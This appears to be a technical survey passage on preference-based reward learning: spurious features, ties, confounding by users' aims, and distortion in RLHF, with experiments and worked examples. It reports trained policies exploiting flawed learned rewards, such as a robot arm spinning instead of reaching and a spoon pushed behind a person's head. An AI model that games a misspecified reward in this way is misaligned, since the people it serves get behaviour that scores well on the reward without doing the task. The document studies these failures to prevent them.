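| Reacher | 96.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 5.7% | 43.7% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 97.0% |
| HalfCheetah | 99.7% | 39.7% | 64.7% | 33.0% | 86.0% |

More comparisons barely helped in Reacher and Itch Scratching. They helped considerably in Feeding, but Tien and colleagues still count that task as a failure because the policy's true reward was −27 at best, compared with 129 for training on the true reward. The number of comparisons grew 67-fold but the number of runs they came from grew only eightfold, so the data grew less than the number of comparisons suggests.

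The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast instead of reaching for the target. In the recorded runs, fast rotation went slightly with high reward, and the network gave it a small positive weight. Suppose the network penalises distance from the target correctly but adds 0.05 for each unit of speed. If recorded speeds go up to 5, this mistake changes a score by at most 0.25 and reverses few comparisons. A policy that spins at a speed of 100 gains 5 from it, which can easily outweigh the penalty for missing the target. (These numbers are invented.)

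In the Feeding task, most recorded runs approached the mouth from the front, where moving the spoon further in the same direction also brings it closer to the mouth. The network rewarded the direction instead of the closeness, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

### Failures with other causes

A robot can also fail because policy training went badly. To check for this, Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score both the policy trained on it and one trained on the true reward. In Reacher, with the largest dataset, the spinning policy scored 45.0 and the competent one 3.4. Training had therefore produced a policy that scored well on the learned reward, so the fault was in the reward.

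HalfCheetah was the exception, because more comparisons did correct its reward. With 780 comparisons, the learned reward wrongly scored the worse policy higher. With 52,326, it gave the competent policy 816 and the policy trained on it only 191, so the remaining failure came from policy training. The researchers attribute the correction to the true reward depending almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model receives directly as an input. They expect that better-tuned training on this reward would produce a good policy.

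In another test, they hid all information about the food from the Feeding reward model. Success was 4.0%, compared with 97.3% when the model had this information. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without seeing the food, so only the reward model needed the missing input. More comparisons cannot supply an input that the model never receives. (The 97.3% is well above the 60.3% in the table. The size of the reward network is a likely reason, since Feeding with the largest dataset was the one case where larger networks steadily improved the policy.)

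Itch Scratching failed because the network did not learn how its inputs combine to determine the reward, even with more data or a larger network. The reward depends on a combination of contact, movement since the last contact and limited force, and the network had all of these as inputs. Performance rose sharply once the researchers added a single input that recorded whether the robot had just scratched.

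Preliminary tests of two remedies from earlier sections gave poor results. A penalty for leaving the training distribution made performance worse. Performance also stayed poor after 50 rounds of adding new comparisons of the current policy's runs. Poor coverage alone does not easily explain this second result, because those runs should have included the behaviour that the original data lacked.

### Features that always appear together

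*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of missing coverage. A robot must pick up a box large enough to store toys, and every comparison pairs a large red box with a small blue one. People choose the large box, but a reward model can fit their choices equally well by rewarding colour instead of size.

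To put numbers on this, let $x_1$ be 1 for a large box and 0 for a small one, and let $x_2$ be 3 for a red box and 0 for a blue one. The larger scale for colour stands for a feature that a network detects more easily. Suppose the true reward is $2x_1$. Every comparison has the feature difference $(1,3)$, so unlimited labels determine only

$$\theta_1+3\theta_2=2$$

The correct weights $(2,0)$ satisfy this equation, but so do the weights $(0,\tfrac23)$, which give size no weight. As with the two South African answers, the labels determine only the sum of the two features' contributions, so the learned weights depend on the training procedure. Gradient descent from zero changes the weights in proportion to the feature difference and stops at $(0.2,\,0.6)$. Colour then accounts for 1.8 of the reward gap of 2, yet the model still predicts every comparison from the same source as well as possible.

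When a small red box is next to a large blue one, the policy can select one feature without the other. The learned reward is 1.8 for the red box and 0.2 for the blue one, so the robot picks the red box, which is too small.

As in the problem with invented citations, more data would eventually correct the reward if the source included even a few mixed pairs. If 1% of comparisons show a large blue box against a small red one, and the true reward gap between them is 2, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1.0 with 1,000 total comparisons and 0.1 with 100,000.

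Developers can look for such exceptions in the data they have. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces small grid worlds for testing this. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. If the recorded agents walk straight to the goal and stop there, the water is calm only at the goal, so calm water looks like the aim.

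One method chooses which runs to label by how much they should reduce uncertainty about the reward model, and sorts all labelled runs into one ranking. In a task with lava, it raised the average return over five training runs from 8.7 to 17.7, mainly because fewer training runs settled on the wrong feature. But choosing comparisons well only helps if the recordings include an agent that stopped away from the goal. In another task, finding the right door, all the methods did badly.

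### Asking people for their reasons

A person who picks the large red box could also say why. Hwang and colleagues propose ReCouPLe, which adds a short reason such as "the cube is larger" to each comparison.

The method represents a recorded run $\tau$ as a vector $\phi(\tau)$. A language model that stays fixed during training turns the task description into a vector $\theta$ and the reason into a vector $\psi$. The reward is $\phi(\tau)^\top\theta$, and the method splits $\phi(\tau)$ into a part along the reason and a remainder:

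$$\phi_\parallel(\tau)=\frac{\phi(\tau)^\top\psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_\perp(\tau)=\phi(\tau)-\phi_\parallel(\tau)$$

The reward splits in the same way, into $r_\parallel$ and $r_\perp$. In the stricter of two versions, training fits the Bradley-Terry model to $r_\parallel$ alone and adds a penalty of $(r_\perp(\tau_A)-r_\perp(\tau_B))^2$, so that only the stated reason can explain the choice. Another term keeps $r_\parallel$ from making up the whole reward. The looser version only encourages $r_\parallel$ to explain more of the difference than $r_\perp$ does.

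Hwang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm with two cubes, where the larger cube was always the correct one. This cube was always red in the Pick task and blue in the Place task. The table shows accuracy after the researchers swapped the colours, by number of comparisons per task.

| Task and method | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick, ordinary reward model | 57.3% | 62.7% | 60.0% | 69.3% |
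| Pick, reasons in a simple extra loss | 54.0% | 61.3% | 62.0% | 76.0% |
| Pick, ReCouPLe (strict) | 73.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 91.3% |
| Place, ordinary reward model | 66.7% | 76.0% | 82.0% | 76.7% |
| Place, reasons in a simple extra loss | 73.3% | 72.0% | 80.0% | 76.0% |
| Place, ReCouPLe (strict) | 74.7% | 84.7% | 94.0% | 92.0% |

According to the researchers, ordinary methods level off because each new comparison repeats the link between colour and preference. The Place results fit this explanation. In Pick, both ordinary methods were still improving at 2,000 comparisons, so it is less certain that they level off there. All the figures are averages of only three training runs.

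A version of the test with camera images gives clearer evidence that models rely on colour. An ordinary model trained only on Pick was right 83.3% of the time with the original colours and 16.7% of the time with swapped colours. These figures add up to 100%, as they would for a model that used only colour.

The network that represents the robot's runs starts with no link between the word "larger" in a reason and anything it observes, so in a single task it could attach the word to the colour red. But the same reason goes with red cubes in Pick and blue cubes in Place, and only size fits both. An ordinary model trained on both tasks without reasons can still reward red in Pick and blue in Place. The reasons therefore let a model use the variation between tasks to learn that size is what matters.

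People would not need to explain every choice. With reasons for a quarter of the comparisons, accuracy on colour-swapped Pick was still 78.3%. But a program wrote all the reasons in these experiments, and people may give vague or mistaken ones.

### Response length

In text, length is often the spurious feature, as colour is in the robot tasks. More complete answers are usually longer, so length correlates with quality in the data, but a policy can also write more without adding anything useful. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses how much weight DPO gives to such a feature.

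Take quality and length as the only features, and scale the differences between compared responses so that each has a mean square of 1. Let $c$ be the correlation between the two differences. Let $\mu_q$ and $\mu_\ell$ be the average leads of the preferred response in quality and length. With unlimited data and small predicted reward gaps, the weight on length is

$$\theta_\ell=\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_\ell-c\,\mu_q}{1-c^2}$$

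Moya and colleagues prove that this kind of weight is "generically" not zero, and conclude that more data from the same source cannot remove it. The exception is when labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and depend only on quality. Preferred responses are then longer only because they are better, so $\mu_\ell=c\,\mu_q$ and the weight on length is zero. For imperfectly correlated features, a permanent length bias therefore needs some further cause, such as labellers who like long answers for their own sake.

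Suppose $c=0.6$ and the preferred response leads by 0.40 in quality. If it also leads by 0.24 in length, the reward model gives length no weight. If labellers' preference for long answers raises the length lead to 0.34, the model gives length about half as much weight as quality, however many comparisons there are. The model is reproducing the labels correctly in that case, so the error is in the labels.

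Even with sound labels, a correlation close to 1 slows learning, because few pairs then separate the two features. At $c=0.99$, measuring the weight on length takes about 50 times as many comparisons as with no correlation.

Neural networks can fail to improve as the number of comparisons grows. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* summarizes one synthetic experiment in which the researchers reversed the correlation between the irrelevant features and true quality. Accuracy stayed at about 25% as the dataset grew from 2,000 to 128,000 comparisons.

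### Training on ties

The remedy that Moya and colleagues propose is to add ties, meaning pairs of equally good responses that differ in irrelevant ways, and to choose the "preferred" response in each at random. If the learned reward gap in a tie is $m$, the average loss over the two possible labels is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

which is lowest at $m=0$. In the example of the boxes, a tie could show a red box and a blue box of the same size. Its feature difference is $(0,3)$, so it pushes $\theta_2$ to zero, and the ordinary comparisons then give $\theta_1=2$. The tie supplies the combination that was missing.

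In the synthetic experiment, accuracy under the reversed correlation rose from about 25% to about 70% when ties made up a quarter of the data. The researchers also trained a language model with 1 billion parameters to recommend hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better, but irrelevant details such as the building's age and lobby size almost always favoured that hotel too.

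| Training data | Original correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ a lot in irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Both kinds of tie added the same amount of data, so the gap between the last two rows comes from what the ties contained.

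In a follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) ask which ties to use when training on all of them is impractical. A tie has no effect if the model already scores both responses equally. Under simplifying assumptions, its expected benefit is proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$, where $m$ is the gap between the two scores, so a tie with a gap of 2 helps about 76 times as much as one with a gap of 0.2. They therefore choose the ties with the largest gaps, which requires only scoring the responses. With 500 ties chosen this way, accuracy on a similar hotel task with reversed correlations was 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties.

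The rule is riskier with real annotators. The researchers made their ties by changing only details they knew were irrelevant. With real annotators, the rule would pick pairs that a person calls equal but the model scores very differently, and the person may have missed a real difference in quality. Ordinary ties can also do harm. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, found that adding tied pairs to standard DPO made translation and summarisation worse. Variants of DPO that treat a tie as a third possible outcome avoided this decline.

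### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Developers often correct length bias more directly, by subtracting a penalty for each token from the reward. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens, four times each. The average response was 204 tokens long with no penalty and 170 with the largest. But average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy had stayed at the original model's level.

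One likely reason is that hedging takes words. In a simplified version of their model, length and confidence are normally distributed under the reference policy, each with a variance of 1, and have correlation $\rho$. If the learned reward gives length a weight of $a$, removing that weight changes the trained policy's average confidence by $-\rho a/\beta$, even though the reward's weight on confidence stays the same. For example, if shorter responses tend to be more confident, with $\rho=-0.3$, and $a$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5, average confidence rises by 0.3 standard deviations.

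The size of this side effect depends on how the features are correlated in the reference policy's responses. A test on a fixed set of other responses doesn't measure that. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a test can give identical results for three different corrections: one that works, one that strengthens another bias, and one that only lowers quality. This is true even if the tester knows the true reward.

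They found a related problem when they checked a published correction for length bias. Across five reward models, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled all prompts. But among responses to the same prompt, four of the models ended up favouring shorter answers.

The language-model experiment is a harsh test because the researchers fixed the length penalty in advance instead of matching it to the reward model's length bias. Some of the lost accuracy may come from too large a penalty. Still, none of the 30 published works they surveyed on reducing bias reported enough to rule out a shift to another bias. They recommend measuring the trained policy's own responses for true quality and at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). These measurements could still miss a growing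 bias in some other feature.

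## Confounding between what people ask and what they prefer

In the robot tasks, a feature such as colour was correlated with the feature people cared about. People's aims or knowledge can likewise be correlated with their prompts. On many platforms the person who compares two answers also wrote the question, and whatever led them to ask it may also affect which answer they like. Such a factor is a confounder, because it influences both which comparisons enter the data and how they turn out. Katarzyna Kobalczyk and Mihaela van der Schaar analyse this problem in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* with tools that medical researchers use to estimate a treatment's effect from patient records.

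### Experts and novices

Suppose half of a chatbot's users are experts and half are novices, but experts write 90% of the technical prompts. Offered a detailed and a terse answer to a technical prompt, experts choose the detailed one 80% of the time and novices 30% of the time. The share of recorded choices that favour detail is then

$$0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.3=0.75$$

If the platform instead assigned technical prompts to users at random, the share would be

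$$0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.3=0.55$$

A reward model fitted to the recorded choices gives detail an advantage of $\log(75/25)\approx1.10$, whereas random assignment would give 0.20. The standard error of the 75% figure is 0.4 percentage points with 10,000 comparisons and 0.04 with a million. More data makes the estimate more precise but leaves it 20 points above the 55% expected under random assignment.

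The figure a developer needs depends on who will use the system. If the same people go on asking technical questions, they will prefer detail 75% of the time. That figure is wrong when the link between person and prompt changes, for example when a university gives the chatbot to first-year students, only 30% of whom would want the detailed answer. The prompts and responses could have the same distribution as in the data, so their density ratios would all equal 1 and would not reveal the change.

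Recording each user's type solves the problem if both types appear. The developer can estimate 80% for experts and 30% for novices, then average the two, weighted by each type's share of all users. This is equivalent to weighting each novice's comparison by $0.5/0.1=5$ and each expert's by $0.5/0.9\approx0.56$. These weights are again density ratios, here over user types. The table shows the effect of novices becoming rarer among 10,000 comparisons on technical prompts.

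| Novices' share of technical prompts | Raw share favouring detail | Weight on a novice's comparison | Estimate after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 1 | 55% ± 0.4 |
| 10% | 75% | 5 | 55% ± 0.8 |
| 1% | 79.5% | 50 | 55% ± 2.3 |
| 0.1% | 79.95% | 500 | 55% ± 7.2 |
| 0% | 80% | undefined | anywhere from 40% to 90% |

Recording the confounder removes the bias but leaves a coverage problem. Thin coverage makes the estimate noisy, which more labels can fix. In the last row, novices' preferences on technical answers are unknown. The true figure could be anywhere from 40%, if all novices wanted terse answers, to 90%, if all wanted detail, and more labels from experts cannot narrow that range.

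### The labels people would have given

In a drug trial, each patient has two potential outcomes, one with the drug and one without, and doctors see only one of them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat preference comparisons the same way. The treatment is the prompt $x$ and the two responses $y$ and $y'$ that a person sees. The potential outcome $L(x;y,y')$ is 1 if that person would prefer $y$ and 0 if they would prefer $y'$. Everyone has a potential outcome for every prompt and pair of responses, but the dataset contains only a few of them. They aim to learn the population average, $\mathbb{E}[L(x;y,y')]$.

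Write $X$, $Y$ and $Y'$ for what a person actually sees and $L$ for the label they give. Three conditions together make the average learnable:

- Consistency: the recorded label is the person's potential outcome for what they saw, $L=L(X;Y,Y')$.
- Unconfoundedness: what people see is statistically independent of their potential outcomes.
- Positivity: every prompt and pair of responses has a positive chance of appearing.

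The proof takes two steps:

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x;y,y')]=\mathbb{E}[L(x;y,y')\mid X=x,Y=y,Y'=y']=\mathbb{E}[L\mid X=x,Y=y,Y'=y']$$

Unconfoundedness justifies the first step because it means that the people who saw this comparison have the same preferences on average as everyone else. Positivity ensures that some people did see it. Consistency justifies the second step. The last expression is an average that a developer can compute from the data.

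Consistency can fail when something other than the text affects the choice. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government site where people compare chatbots' answers, and warns that a faster response may seem more fluent or reliable. The same person could then label the same two texts differently, depending on how quickly each appeared.

In the example of experts and novices, unconfoundedness fails. If a variable $C$ records the user's type, the conditions need to hold only within each type. The population average is then

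$$\mathbb{E}[L(x;y,y')]=\sum_c P(C=c)\;\mathbb{E}[L\mid X=x,Y=y,Y'=y',C=c]$$

This is the weighted calculation above. Positivity within each type is called overlap. It is harder to satisfy than positivity in the data as a whole, because every type of user must have a chance of seeing every comparison.

### Overlap in features instead of exact texts

Overlap, like all-policy coverage, is unachievable for exact texts, and the remedy is again to work with features. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar assume latent sufficiency, meaning that a limited set of features captures everything in the texts that affects the reward. Some features, $z^X$, such as topic or task type, depend only on the prompt. Others, $z^T$, depend on the prompt and response together, such as whether the answer is correct, or on the response's style and length.

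Positivity then has to hold only for features:

$$0<P(Z^X=z^X,\;Z^T=z^T,\;Z'^T=z'^T)<1$$

for every combination of values. A developer can then predict people's choice between two new answers by averaging the choices on old answers with matching features.

A reward term that depends only on the prompt cancels out of every comparison between responses to that prompt. The condition should still include the prompt's features, because they can change which response is better. Suppose conciseness $z$ runs from 0 to 1 and the reward is $-(z-\gamma)^2$, where the best level $\gamma$ is 0.8 for summaries and 0.4 for stories. A response at 0.8 then scores 0.16 higher than one at 0.4 if both are summaries, and 0.16 lower if both are stories. A reward model trained only on comparisons of summaries would learn to prefer stories that are too concise.

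The condition is sufficient but, as the paper acknowledges, stricter than necessary. It requires every combination of features because it assumes nothing about how they combine. A linear reward needs much less, as in the earlier example where two disconnected groups of answers were enough to rank all four. But the linear model fills in the missing combinations by assumption, and the data cannot confirm that the assumption is right.

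Latent sufficiency is also difficult because a network has to learn the features from the same data. As in the robot tasks, the network can reward a feature that only correlates with quality. If it misses a feature that matters, its estimates for the others include the missing feature's effect.

### Truthful answers that also follow instructions

The first of the paper's two experiments tests thin overlap between features, without any confounding by users. Each response in UltraFeedback has ratings from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for instruction following. The researchers defined the true reward as a quarter of the truthfulness rating plus three quarters of the instruction-following rating, and labelled the response with the higher reward as preferred. They then built four training sets of 15,000 comparisons, each with a different correlation between the two responses' difference in truthfulness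 and their difference in instruction following.

The reward model was a small network on fixed features from Llama-3-8B. It was trained only on the texts and labels, without the ratings. The first test set had the same correlation as the training data. The second contained only conflicts, in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, so its correlation was −0.8. The table shows average accuracy over three training runs.

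| Correlation in training | Test with the same correlation | Test with conflicts only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on the usual kind of pair barely changes, so evaluation on held-out data would again miss most of the decline. UltraFeedback as a whole has a correlation of 0.63, close to that in the third row.

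Only part of the gap between the columns comes from poor overlap. Even with no correlation in training, accuracy is 4.8 points lower on conflicts, probably because the two ratings favor opposite responses and leave a smaller difference in reward. The correlation lowers accuracy from 64.5% to 57.8%.

This is a shortage of informative pairs, since every training set contained some conflicts. About 7,500 of the 15,000 pairs are conflicts at a correlation of zero and about 2,150 at 0.9, by the formula for normally distributed qualities in the section on the regret bound. More comparisons should therefore help, but the experiment doesn't measure how many are needed because every training set was the same size.

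### Helpful and harmless aims

The second experiment deals with people's aims. In the helpfulness part of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, people asked for assistance and judged which answer was more helpful. In the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and judged which answer was less harmful. Each aim therefore appears with only one type of prompt. Earlier researchers had added synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as which answer to an ordinary request for help is less harmful.

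Kobalczyk and van der Schaar mixed original and added labels to make six training sets of 30,000 comparisons. The share in which aim and prompt type matched ran from 50%, where the aim says nothing about the prompt, to 100%, as in the original data. All the models received the labeller's aim as an input, but not the prompt type. They compared three designs:

- The base model adds the aim to the text features and passes everything through one network.
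- The multihead model first turns the text into a shared representation without seeing the aim. Two separate output layers then score it, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness.
- The adversarial model adds a second network to the multihead design. This network tries to guess the aim from the shared representation, and training rewards the representation for making the guess fail.

The adversarial design targets a specific mistake. When aim and prompt type nearly always match, the representation can encode the prompt type and let it stand in for quality. If $L_R$ is the usual loss on comparisons and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the guessing network's loss, training solves

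$$\min_{\text{reward model}}\;\max_{\text{guesser}}\;L_R-\lambda L_{\text{adv}}$$

with $\lambda=1$. The guesser tries to make $L_{\text{adv}}$ small, and the reward model tries to keep it large while still predicting people's choices.

The next table gives accuracy on new comparisons in which aim and prompt type did not match, averaged over five runs.

| Matches in training | Mismatched comparisons in training | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
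|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15,000 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 60% | 12,000 | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% |
| 70% | 9,000 | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 80% | 6,000 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 3,000 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

On matching comparisons, accuracy moved the other way. The adversarial model rose from 66.3% in the first row to 68.4% in the last.

All three designs fail without overlap, and the adversarial model does worst. The training data then contain no labels showing what someone concerned with harm thinks of an ordinary request for help, and changing the network's design does not supply them. The design matters a good deal once there are a few mismatched comparisons. The first 3,000 give the adversarial model about half the improvement it gets from 15,000, but give the base model only a fifth. The base model appears to memorise them, since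 at 90% it was right on 73.7% of the mismatched comparisons it had trained on but only 55.9% of new ones.

Some of the advantage has nothing to do with confounding, since the multihead model beats the base model by 2.9 points even when aim and prompt type are unrelated. The adversarial penalty more clearly addresses the correlation, because its lead over the multihead model grows from 0.8 points in the first row to 2.6 at 90%.

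The models always received the labeller's aim, although the paper presents the experiment as a study of confounding. The experiment therefore corresponds to the table of experts and novices with the user type recorded, and it measures the harm from limited overlap. It does not test the case where the aim is missing from the data. The strength of the correlation is also artificial, so the experiment gives little evidence of how strong confounding is on a real platform.

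### When nobody recorded the confounder

Full overlap in the texts does not remove the bias if the platform's log omits user type. Suppose the log contains every technical prompt and every pair of answers thousands of times. The coverage coefficient is then 1, but the estimate is still 75%. No analysis of the log can distinguish the platform's users from a population in which everyone chooses detail 75% of the time, because both would produce exactly the same log. For that second population, 75% would be the right answer under random assignment too.

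Knowing that experts write 90% of technical prompts, but not which ones, would help the developer only a little. The two groups' preferences, weighted 0.9 and 0.1, would have to average 75%, but the population figure could still be anywhere from 42% to 86%. Pessimism doesn't correct the error because its margin covers only statistical error. With 10,000 comparisons, the margin would be about one point, while the error is 20 points.

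Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, prove a result about what does help. In their setting users choose which language model to use and then rate its output. A reader who likes concise prose may pick a model known for it and also rate concise summaries highly, so the logged ratings flatter that model. Their remedy combines a small experiment that assigns models at random with the ability to rerun any model on a stored prompt. Let $\bar r(x,m)$ be the average rating of output $m$ for prompt $x$ in the experiment. The value of model $a$ on that prompt is

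$$q(x,a)=\mathbb{E}_{m\sim a(x)}\big[\bar r(x,m)\big]$$

Rerunning the model produces the outputs, and the experiment provides unbiased ratings of them. The formula does not use the logged data. That data can make the estimate of $\bar r$ less noisy, but it cannot replace the experiment, however much of it there is.

Coverage still matters because the formula holds only for outputs that the experiment could have produced. The formula also assumes that the user's hidden state affects the output only through the prompt and the choice of model. This assumption fails in longer conversations, where the user's replies shape what the model writes next.

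An unbiased estimate from very few labels can still be worse than a biased one from many. Jin and Syrgkanis tested this with simulated users and 20 models' summaries of news articles, measuring regret on a scale from 0 to 1. A reward model trained only on a log of 2,000 ratings had a regret of 0.0128, compared with 0.0170 for one trained on 20 randomised ratings and 0.0121 for one trained on 200. These differences are close to the noise, since the regret with 20 randomised ratings was 0.0140 in the runs with a larger log, even though that method doesn't use the log. At least in this test, training on the confounded log led to about as good a choice of model as training on the randomised ratings.

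A person's beliefs can hide preferences in a similar way. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) studies users with confirmation bias, who give too much weight to evidence for what they already believe. Observation alone cannot distinguish such a user from an unbiased user in a different environment, but a planned block of interventions can.

When an experiment is impossible, other variables can sometimes take its place. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, list unmeasured confounding, insufficient coverage and differences between settings as three separate challenges. They address confounding with instruments and proxies. An instrument changes what people do without otherwise affecting the outcome. For example, a chatbot could suggest technical questions to a random half of its users, which would change what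 people ask but presumably not what they like. A proxy is a recorded variable that carries information about the unmeasured confounder. Their method applies pessimism to the remaining statistical error only after these variables have made the answer identifiable. Their analysis covers offline reinforcement learning with recorded outcomes, so applying it to comparisons would take further work.

### A confounder that is missing only at deployment

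Sometimes the data record the confounder but the deployed system cannot see it. A hospital's records may contain patients' social circumstances, for instance, while the law forbids a decision tool to use them. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, bound the regret in such cases. Their work concerns logged decisions with numerical rewards and does not cover preference data, but the bound makes a useful contrast. Leaving out constants, it is

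$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\Delta+O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right),\qquad \Delta=J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_X^*)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy with full information and $\pi_X^*$ is the best policy that uses only what is available at deployment. More data shrinks the second term but not the gap $\Delta$.

If experts and novices in the example ask technical questions equally often, a chatbot with access to the user's type can give experts detailed answers and novices terse ones. This gives $0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.7=75\%$ of users the kind of answer they would choose. Without access to the type, the chatbot can do no better than give everyone detailed answers, which 55% would choose. Collecting more comparisons does not reduce this 20-point gap.

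With an unrecorded confounder, the learner converges to a wrong estimate and cannot detect the error. If the variable is a runtime confounder, the learner still converges to the best policy available without it, provided that the records contain all the confounders and overlap holds. The developer can then also estimate $\Delta$ from the records and weigh it against the burden of obtaining the variable, here by asking users whether they are experts.

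### Users who disagree

Random assignment makes the 55% figure correct, but that figure still mixes two groups who want different things. A single reward model fitted to such a mixture may not favour the response with the highest average value. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss. They assume each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma\big(\kappa(u(y)-u(y'))\big)$, where a larger $\kappa$ (written $\beta$ in the paper) means more decisive choices. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the learned policy, so 1 is perfect. They also assume all users compare pairs from the same distribution, which rules out confounding.

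Some distortion is unavoidable. Take $\kappa=5$, and suppose that 20% of users give response A a utility of 1 and everything else 0. The other 80% give A a utility of 0 and everything else 0.1. A's supporters choose it 99% of the time and the others choose it 38% of the time, so it wins half of its comparisons. All other pairs are also even. The comparisons contain no trace of A's advantage, although its average utility is 0.20 and that of every other response is 0.08. If each user makes only one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

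$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

which is about 2.5 for $\kappa=5$. Here even unlimited data on every pair are not enough.

RLHF can do much worse than this when the comparisons come from a different distribution than the reference policy. The next table shows their counterexample, adapted to $\kappa=5$.

| Response | Utility for 97% of users | Utility for 3% of users | Average utility | Wins against $c$ |
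|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 | 3.2% |
| $b$ | 0 | 1 | 0.030 | 3.6% |
| $c$ | 1 | 0 | 0.970 | – |

In a direct comparison, $a$ beats $b$ 71% of the time. But if nearly all comparisons involve $c$, the reward model scores $a$ and $b$ by how they do against $c$, and it ranks $b$ higher. If the reference policy gives $a$ and $b$ half the time each and almost never gives $c$, the limit on KL divergence effectively restricts the RLHF policy to $a$ and $b$. RLHF then moves the policy to $b$, whose average utility is about a sixth of $a$'s. With $\kappa=10$, $a$'s average utility is about 500 times $b$'s, and this ratio grows exponentially with $\kappa$.

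Gölz and colleagues left open how well RLHF performs when the data match the reference policy. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, answer this question for a version of RLHF with clipped rewards. They trace the exponential loss to the mismatch between the data and the reference policy. If $B$ is an upper bound on the log density ratio between the two, then for a representative strength of the KL penalty, distortion is of order $\kappa B$, up to logarithmic factors. With no mismatch, it is of order $\kappa$, which is the best any method can do up to a constant. In the table, comparisons drawn from the reference policy would mostly be between $a$ and $b$, and $a$ would win.

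The logarithm makes this reassuring for moderate mismatches, and their summary for general readers calls the loss relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. The counterexample requires an extreme mismatch. Suppose the KL limit is $\log 2$, as in the original proof, and comparisons of $a$ with $b$ are too rare to affect the rewards. RLHF then gives $b$ 95% of the time only if the reference policy gives $c$ less than about once in $10^{39}$ responses. If $c$ appears once in ten billion responses, RLHF uses most of its KL allowance to make $c$ more common, which pleases most users, and gives $b$ only 64% of the time.

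Nash learning from human feedback avoids the problem. It searches the policies within the KL limit for an unbeaten one, the goal described earlier for cyclic preferences. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the unavoidable level above, whatever distribution the pairs come from. With finite data, it still needs enough comparisons of every response, and the number required grows with the inverse square of the rarest response's share of the data.

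### Collecting comparisons differently

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar regard random assignment of prompts and responses across a representative population as the gold standard. Random assignment breaks the link between person and prompt even if nobody has identified the confounder. The randomized data can supplement ordinary data rather than replace it. In the example, 100 randomly assigned comparisons would give an estimate near 55% with a standard error of 5 points, which is enough to show that the 75% figure is biased. Adding a million comparisons from the log would not reveal that bias. However, random assignment makes people judge answers to questions they would not have asked. A novice may choose carelessly between two technical answers, and their label is then weak evidence of what they would want if they needed the answer.

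**Recorded aims.** Platforms can ask people for their aim or the reason behind a choice, or infer it from their history. How much this helps depends on how accurate the record is. Suppose users in the example state whether they are experts, and 80% of them state it correctly. Adjusting for the stated type lowers the estimate only from 75% to 72%. If 95% state it correctly, the estimate falls to 63%. Experts write so many more technical prompts that a small share of them calling themselves novices is enough to supply most of the technical prompts attributed to novices. A developer also cannot verify from the comparisons alone that the recorded aim is the only confounder.

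Recording people's aims does not supply the missing combinations of aims and requests, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also recommend generating pairs of responses that differ in a single feature and showing them to all groups of users. They suggest choosing features the model is least certain about. In the experiment on aims, this would mean asking some people to judge the harmlessness of answers to everyday requests.

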